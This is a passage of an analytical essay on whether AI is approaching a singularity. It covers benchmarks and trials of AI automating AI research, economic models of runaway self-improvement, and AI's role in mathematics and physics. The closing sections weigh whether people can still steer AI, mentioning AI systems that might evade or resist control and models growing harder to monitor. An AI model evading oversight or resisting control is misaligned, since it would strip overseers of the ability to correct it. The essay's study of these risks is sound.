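| CORE-Bench | Reproduce a paper's results from its code | 21.5% (2024) | 95.5% (2025) |
| MLE-Bench | Compete in machine-learning contests | 16.9% (2024) | 64.4% (2026) |
| PostTrainBench | Improve a small model by further training | – | 25–28% (2026), against 51% for people |

Clark concluded that AI could already automate large parts of AI engineering, perhaps all of it. He gave a probability of more than 60% that an AI system will be able to build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028, though he did not expect this in 2026. OpenAI wants to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 that could set its own research questions (Fortune, 2026).

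Clark doubts that AI can yet invent radical new ideas, but he argues that it may not need them to improve AI. Researchers mostly make progress by enlarging a system, seeing what breaks and fixing it, while inventions such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart. If he is right, an uncreative AI could keep improving AI, though more slowly than a creative one.

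This is a reasonable account of how the field has worked, but it assumes that the supply of routine improvements will last. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps with the apple harvest. Agents do contribute to advanced research, but so far they have been picking the low-hanging fruit, and the robot's speed on the easy apples does not show how fast it will pick the rest.

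### Why a share of code is not a speed-up

AI can write 80% of the code while barely reducing the time the work takes. If an engineer spends as long instructing and correcting an AI as she would have spent writing the code herself, the AI is counted as the author of every line, but she saves no time. Writing code is also only part of research, so the bottleneck formula applies.

In METR's first trial, in early 2025, 16 experienced developers worked on their own open-source projects, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (plausible range 2% to 39%), but the developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster.

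That result is out of date because the tools have improved so much. METR began a larger trial in August 2025 and described it in February (METR, 2026). Ten developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with an uncertainty range from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less time, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. Neither result alone rules out the possibility that AI made no difference.

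METR thinks the real gain was probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and others would not take part at all, so the trial missed the work on which AI helps most. METR calls its own data "only very weak evidence" of how much the speed-up has grown. Such a trial is now hard to run because few people will agree to work without AI. The developers also did not work at AI companies, where AI would have to speed up its own development.

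Surveys are easier to run but less reliable. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in the spring, and their median estimates were that AI made them 3 times as fast and their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's own staff, who knew how far people had misjudged themselves in the first trial, reported the smallest gains in value. In March, 130 research staff at Anthropic gave a median estimate that they produced about 4 times as much with AI, though the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic for relying on an earlier staff survey in a risk report, because the survey had a small sample and because of how its questions were worded.

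Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to work out a speed-up from Anthropic's eightfold rise in code. He assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps with nothing else. In a standard economic model, research output then rises with the square root of code output:

√8 ≈ 2.8

If the non-coding half of the work were a strict bottleneck, people would have no use for more than twice as much code. Since they produce eight times as much, Kwa infers that extra code can partly substitute for other work. He also takes seriously the possibility that much of the new code is long-winded or barely useful. If AI uses nearly twice as many lines for the same job, his estimate of how much more each researcher gets done drops to about 2 times. His central guess is 2.5 times, though some of his colleagues disagree.

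The company as a whole speeds up by less, because AI research depends on chips as well as people. Kwa borrows a formula in which researchers who are 2.8 times as productive make progress only about 1.8 times as fast:

2.83^0.55 ≈ 1.77

This fits Anthropic's statement in April that AI was "well short" of doubling the company's overall pace of progress. Kwa says a company's computing power triples every year. By the same formula, that increase speeds up its research by about 1.6 times without any help from AI. Rapid progress at an AI company is therefore poor evidence of a loop, since buying chips would also produce it.

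### The condition for a runaway

Suppose a company stops buying hardware and AI does all of its research. Let A be the quality of its software, measured by how much work the same chips can do with it, and suppose A grows in proportion to K^r, where K is all the research done so far. The exponent r measures the returns to research, or how much further research improves the software, and it is low if ideas are getting hard to find.

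Doubling A requires multiplying K by 2^(1/r). The next doubling therefore needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last one, but the software doing the research is now twice as good. So each doubling takes

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^((1 − r)/r)

times as long as the one before. Everything depends on whether r is above or below 1. The last column assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

| r | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) |
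|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 12.3 years |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 3.1 years |

If r stayed at 1.2, infinitely many doublings would fit into about four and a half years. In the general growth equation, e = 1 − 1/r, so r is above 1 exactly when e is above zero.

Nobody knows r with any precision. To estimate it, economists would have to compare past software improvements with the research that went into them, but AI companies have added people and chips at the same time and publish little about either. Li and colleagues take a range for e from earlier work that runs from below zero to well above it, so r could be above or below 1. Their illustrative value for e, 0.39, corresponds to an r of about 1.6.

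A high r would still not mean that the runaway has begun, because AI does not yet do all the research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask instead whether today's mixture of people and AI could sustain an acceleration. They measure AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. They calculate that progress would keep accelerating by itself if each additional point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Based on how much engineers say AI helps them, they roughly estimate that each point has raised productivity by 9% since coding agents appeared.

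The loop would then be about three-fifths as strong as it needs to be. METR, where the lead author works, calls this calibration a loose first draft. The 9% may be too high, since engineers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and the 15% comes from a model with several uncertain inputs. But the gain per point has been rising, and the METR researchers say they "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration".

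A feedback loop below the threshold for runaway growth can still multiply the gains from research. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the loop with a reproduction number, like the one for an epidemic, which determines whether an improvement's effects grow or shrink over later generations. If the number is 0.6, an improvement worth 10 points leads to 6 more points in the next model, then 3.6, then about 2.2, and the total approaches 25. The feedback multiplies the original gain by two and a half, but it dies out unless researchers keep supplying new improvements. If the number is 1.1, the same 10 points lead to 11 more, then 12.1, and so on without limit. Because these increases are small at first, a runaway could start before anyone saw an acceleration.

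### Fixed models and limited chips

Riemer and Peter, researchers at the University of Sydney, argue that AI cannot make itself smarter because its settings are frozen after training. They accept that models generate training data and write code that improves the systems around them, but say that people start each round of this work and that a smarter model requires new data, tens of thousands of chips and an enormous amount of energy.

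OpenAI's draft model complicates this objection. GPT-5.6 Sol designed the experiments, started the training and intervened when the hardware failed, all without changing its own settings. This work made the system faster but not smarter, so the Sydney researchers are still right about that example. But a chain of fixed models could still produce runaway improvement if AI did nearly all the research and r was above 1, regardless of who approved the training runs.

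The limit on chips is a more serious objection. The calculation with r already holds hardware fixed, so a shortage of new chips does not by itself prevent a runaway, but researchers also need chips for experiments. An idea about large models may work only at full size, and then researchers have to wait for a large, expensive experiment, however many ideas their agents produce. Cunningham and colleagues note that past software improvements came while computing power was growing, so an estimate of r from those years may not hold once that growth stops. They also list data and human judgement as possible bottlenecks.

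One reply is that AI can get more computation out of the same chips, as GPT-5.6 Sol did, but each such saving is limited because no kernel can do arithmetic faster than the chip allows. A better reply is that AI may learn to choose experiments well and so need fewer of them. Choosing them well takes judgement, which is still the models' weakest area, though it is improving.

Human review is already a bottleneck at Anthropic, which says its engineers now produce code faster than their colleagues can review it. The company estimates that its automated reviewer would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website.

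### Sidley and Rosman

Two South African experts disagree on whether the singularity has begun, but both look for recursive self-improvement as the sign that it has. TechCentral (2026) put the question to Steven Boykey Sidley, a partner at the firm Bridge Capital, and Benjamin Rosman, a professor of computer science at the University of the Witwatersrand. Sidley does not rely on usual signs such as the advances in mathematics or drug discovery, and Rosman does not care whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation.

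Sidley says that the test is met, because "the next version of Claude will be designed and written by … Claude", with people only at the edges. TechCentral objects that he is forecasting. The 80% figure concerns code, and designing a successor also means deciding on its architecture, its training data and how to test it. Anthropic's later index supports the objection, because in August Claude led about a quarter of the research and did none of it entirely alone. If Claude's share keeps rising as it did between February and August, Sidley's claim may soon become accurate.

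Rosman "would not confidently say" that the singularity is here, but he would see it as an important step towards one if AI began "materially accelerating the creation of better AI". If Kwa's estimates are even roughly right, this is already happening. Rosman and Kwa may therefore disagree less than they seem to, since AI can substantially speed up its own development long before it can do the work alone. METR made the same point about Anthropic's risk report, which it said had overlooked a large acceleration before full automation.

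Rosman also warns that most of the evidence will be inside the companies, so outsiders will depend partly on what the companies disclose. Anthropic published the 80% figure in an essay that argues for its own safety policies, and OpenAI's figures on savings appeared in an article promoting a product. Cunningham and colleagues most want the companies to publish how fast their software is becoming more efficient, how they divide spending between staff, data and chips, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. The last figure would be much more informative than AI's share of code.

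### Whether theorems feed back into AI

A proof written by AI improves the next AI only if someone can use it for that purpose. The Riemann hypothesis is about where the zeros of a function lie, which does not help anyone train a language model. The new algorithm for linear programming looks more practical, but training a language model is not a linear programme. Classifiers at the Large Hadron Collider improve measurements of the Higgs boson rather than AI itself. The gains that Anthropic and OpenAI report in their own research come from code, experiments and troubleshooting.

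AI could speed up its own development by two indirect routes. One is the slow loop that Altman described in 2025, in which AI brings in money that pays for more data centres. A famous proof contributes to this loop by attracting customers and investors. Cunningham and colleagues include such a loop in their models.

The other is skill, since an AI that is good at proofs may also be good at AI research. If so, the theorems are a sign of an ability that matters to the loop. In May, Clark cautiously treated mathematics as such a sign. His main example was a project in which mathematicians used an AI to attempt about 700 problems posed by Paul Erdős and got 13 solutions, one of them mildly interesting. The results since then are far more impressive, but they do not resolve his other doubt, that mathematics and computer science may be unusually suited to AI. Anthropic expects skill to spread in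 the opposite direction, from automated AI research to the rest of science.

In its own development, AI has done best on tasks where a computer can score the answer, such as making a kernel faster. Mathematics has this property too, because Lean can check a proof. Agents failed where nobody could supply such a score, as in the tests of open-ended AI research that Narayanan, Kapoor and colleagues ran. The proofs of 2026 are therefore good evidence that AI can take over the parts of AI research that have a quick, reliable score, but much weaker evidence about the rest.

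## Whether the change can be reversed

A runaway process that people could still stop might not lead to a singularity, so the transition view also needs its fourth premise, that nobody can undo the change. A "point of no return" can mean that nobody can unlearn what AI has discovered, that scientists depend on AI too much to give it up, or that people can no longer control its development. Only the last of these is part of the singularity that Good and Vinge described. The other two conditions existed before AI, since discoveries were already permanent and scientists already depended on computers and particle accelerators.

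### What nobody can unlearn

The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture fits on three lines, and no law or boycott could make mathematicians believe the conjecture again. Methods also remain available once they are known, so anyone with enough chips can now try using a model to search for proofs and Lean to reject the invalid ones.

Baker compares AI to nuclear weapons. He thinks debating whether either is good or bad is unhelpful because both exist. In his view, mathematicians should ask what they need to protect before AI irreversibly destroys it. His comparison also suggests that people can cut back a technology even if they can't forget how to build it. Governments have dismantled most of the nuclear warheads they once had.

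Even mathematicians who refuse to use AI will find it hard to keep its results out of their work. Max Weinreich wants departments to reserve some posts for people who avoid AI and to give AI-free papers more weight in promotions. Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* (2026) points out that his proposal leaves unclear whether an AI-free paper could cite results obtained with AI. If half of all new papers involve AI and a mathematician cites five new papers at random, the chance that all five are AI-free is (1/2)⁵, or about 3%.

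A proof can also outlast people's understanding of it, as Gowers fears and as a mathematician warns in a Channel NewsAsia commentary. Even if Claude's 250,000 pages are preserved, people will lose what is in them if nobody learns to read them.

### Who can afford to stop

By late November 2026, about half of new mathematics papers disclosed a contribution from AI, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?*. The true share is probably higher, because researchers have tended to underreport their use of it. Caparelli Piochi's *Credit Where Credit Is Due* cites an estimate by Liang and colleagues that 9–16% of papers in a large sample from 2023 and 2024 had used AI, while fewer than 3% disclosed it. But a disclosure can cover anything from polished English to the main idea of a proof, so the figure doesn't measure how much mathematicians need AI.

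People without permanent jobs have the most to lose. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) reports a survey of 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions, mostly in the United States, conducted between 17 September and 8 October. Of the respondents, 69.9% said their chance of continuing in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *New Survey*, which covers the same survey, only 9% said their chance had risen, 77% felt less motivated to do research because of AI, and 55% disliked using it for research, while 31% liked it.

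These numbers are a warning, but they don't measure how many people will leave. The three MIT researchers call their survey an informal temperature check. They spread it through department mailing lists and word of mouth, so people who were worried about AI may have been more likely to answer. The question about staying in mathematics recorded only the direction of the change, so someone whose chance fell from 90% to 85% counts the same as someone about to quit. It also didn't record the cause, though it came straight after a question about AI. Almost everyone answered before 6 October, when OpenAI released hundreds of results at once, and opinion may have become more pessimistic since.

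In their written answers, respondents describe pressures that can lead people to depend on a tool they dislike. One would strongly prefer never to use AI in mathematics but feels pressure to keep up with those who do. This respondent would "strictly abide" by common rules if the field agreed on any. Another has an adviser who expects heavy use. A doctoral student who avoids AI sees others who use it publish more, and suspects that some of them understate their use.

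A mathematician who stops using AI falls behind those who continue, so this kind of dependence could be reversed if everyone agreed to stop. The Leiden Declaration and the new conference rules are both attempts to set common norms. But each person gains by breaking such an agreement, and half-hearted disclosure makes violations hard to detect.

### Whether researchers are losing their skills

Agreement would not help people who had lost the ability to work without AI, or had never acquired it. One respondent to the survey sometimes asks AI to explain an argument instead of working through it, and says that each time they do this, it becomes harder to work through the next one alone. Another gets stuck less often but finds it hard to look for a sixth idea when AI has just offered five, and has missed obvious observations as a result.

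Senior mathematicians share this worry. The University of Washington's *How AI is changing the nature of mathematical research* describes how doctoral students spend years on technical details and learn to sense when an approach is promising and when it is leading them astray. In The Indian Express' *‘Like a conversation with a fellow mathematician over coffee’*, Vamsi Pritham Pingali fears that students could get publishable results from AI without learning to solve problems. Etingof, an MIT mathematician, advises beginners to keep up with the mathematics in anything they discuss with AI (Etingof, 2026).

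The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence here is testimony, and METR's first trial showed that people can misjudge how AI affects their own work. A student who feels duller may be right, or may only be noticing how slow unaided work always was. To find out, researchers would have to test students working without AI and compare those who had relied on it with similar students who had not.

The evidence from physics covers how recent graduates use AI, but it doesn't show whether they could still do the work by hand. Physics Today's *Recent physics degree recipients use AI at work* lists writing code, automating repetitive tasks and learning new concepts among the common uses. New PhDs were more likely than new bachelors to use AI for building machine-learning models and solving hard equations. Some graduates are clearly gaining skills. One postdoc told the American Institute of Physics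 about developing AI models to speed up particle physics. Schwartz's experiment is a better reason for concern, because he caught Claude's wrong formula only because he had done such calculations for decades.

### If all research use of AI stopped tomorrow

Imagining that every researcher in the world stopped using AI tomorrow helps show which changes would last. This thought experiment is reasoning rather than evidence, and the recovery times are guesses.

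Nearly all the results in mathematics would remain. Lean is ordinary software, so computers could still check the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Programmers could still use the new algorithm for linear programming. Mathematicians would lose the ability to produce such results at the pace of 2026. They would also lose their best help in reading them, because they could no longer ask Claude to explain a page it had written.

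People who trained before 2025 could probably return to their old working habits within months, because they gave them up so recently. Students who had relied on AI might need another year or two to learn what they had skipped. Replacing people who left the field would take longest. Training a school-leaver to become an independent mathematician takes roughly ten years, so if many of the respondents who now doubt their future did leave, the gap would last about that long. In that case the field would recover to its 2024 pace rather than its November 2026 pace.

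In particle physics, the answer depends on what counts as AI. If the ban covered only language models and agents, the experiments would lose some recent help with code and little else. Somebody would have to learn how the programs the agents had written worked, which might take months.

A ban on classifiers would be far worse. LHCb would have to replace the learned algorithms that choose most of the data it keeps, and every experiment would need new rules for identifying particles. In the five Higgs analyses that physicists did both with and without machine learning, they would have needed 15% to 125% more data to match the machine-learning result without it. A measurement that needs ten years of data today would then need 11.5 to 22.5 years. Physicists could probably write and test replacement rules in a few years, perhaps before the upgraded collider starts around 2030, but the rules would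 not restore the lost sensitivity. Few of today's doctoral students can have done a major analysis without machine learning, since physicists had stopped reporting such results by 2018.

So particle physicists probably depend more on their classifiers than mathematicians do on language models, and hardly anyone considered the classifiers a singularity. Heavy dependence can build up over decades of ordinary progress, which makes it poor evidence that a singularity has begun.

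### Whether people can still steer

The thought experiment assumes that somebody could give the order and everyone would obey. In the classic singularity, nobody can give an order that everyone will obey. This could happen because AI systems evade or resist control, or because companies and governments can't agree to use the off switches, even if every switch still works.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, at the end of November, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, proposed "evolving limits" on how far superintelligence may exceed people. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly well-intentioned AI might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. Their proposal makes sense only if the world has not crossed the event horizon that Altman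 announced in 2025, because no limit could matter after that.

To set the thresholds they favour perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If the model gave probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ to the n tokens that actually came next, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A model that always gives the right token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. Lower perplexity means better prediction. But companies split text into tokens differently. If a second model splits the same passage into half as many tokens and gives the whole passage the same probability, its perplexity is 4², or 16, though it predicts the text equally well. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki,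 OpenAI's chief scientist, who had proposed the measure a week earlier, admits that scores are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning.

The proposal lacks most of what it would need to restrain AI development. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) noted that Pachocki's version did not specify which safety milestone would let developers pass the first limit, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it. Altman and Brockman also left enforcement open. The existing agreement is no stronger. On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed a White House accord on superintelligence, which Trump called "morally binding" rather than legally enforceable, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*.

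Pauses that companies have already made are better evidence. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security, and says this hurt its competitive position. InfoCom reports that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new models by six weeks. People at both companies could therefore still stop this work, at least briefly. But Altman and Brockman complain that they make such decisions without knowing whether rivals keep to similar standards. Mathematicians face the same problem, with far less money at stake.

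Cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret, has provided the closest thing to a real test of outside control. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the US government that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. According to the article, the government asked them to pause, and it is unclear whether all of them did. It also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and that the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew.

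The Block's *NSA weighs restrictions on AI-powered cryptography research* (2026) summarises a Reuters report in which anonymous sources said that all three companies had paused the work at the NSA's request, Anthropic from October and Google from November. The agency is also considering security clearances for people who do such research and a right to see important findings first, though Reuters could not establish whether these would become formal requirements.

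OpenAI and Anthropic replied in a joint statement on 5 December that did not mention a pause. They said that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, reported them promptly and restricted access to the findings. They are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not keep adversaries from making the same discoveries. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that the NSA's effort would fail because foreign companies would do the research instead.

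If the reports are right, a government noticed a dangerous line of AI research and got at least some of the leading companies to stop it within months. That counts against the claim that people can no longer control AI. Soghoian's objection is strong where the aim is to keep a mathematical fact secret, because others could always have found the same weaknesses. It is weaker as an argument that people have lost control of AI, since a foreign laboratory that continued the research would still be following human decisions. But this was an easy case, because it involved one narrow subject, three American companies and a threat that everybody understood. Halting AI's work on its own development would disrupt the companies' core business.

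Steering may also get harder. OpenAI acknowledges that its models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable, which is why it wants the first threshold to depend on monitoring. Pachocki expects that AI could help produce fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027, and that these could outpace progress in monitoring. On that timetable, the companies have perhaps a year to agree on a first limit. Pachocki has not yet suggested a number for it.
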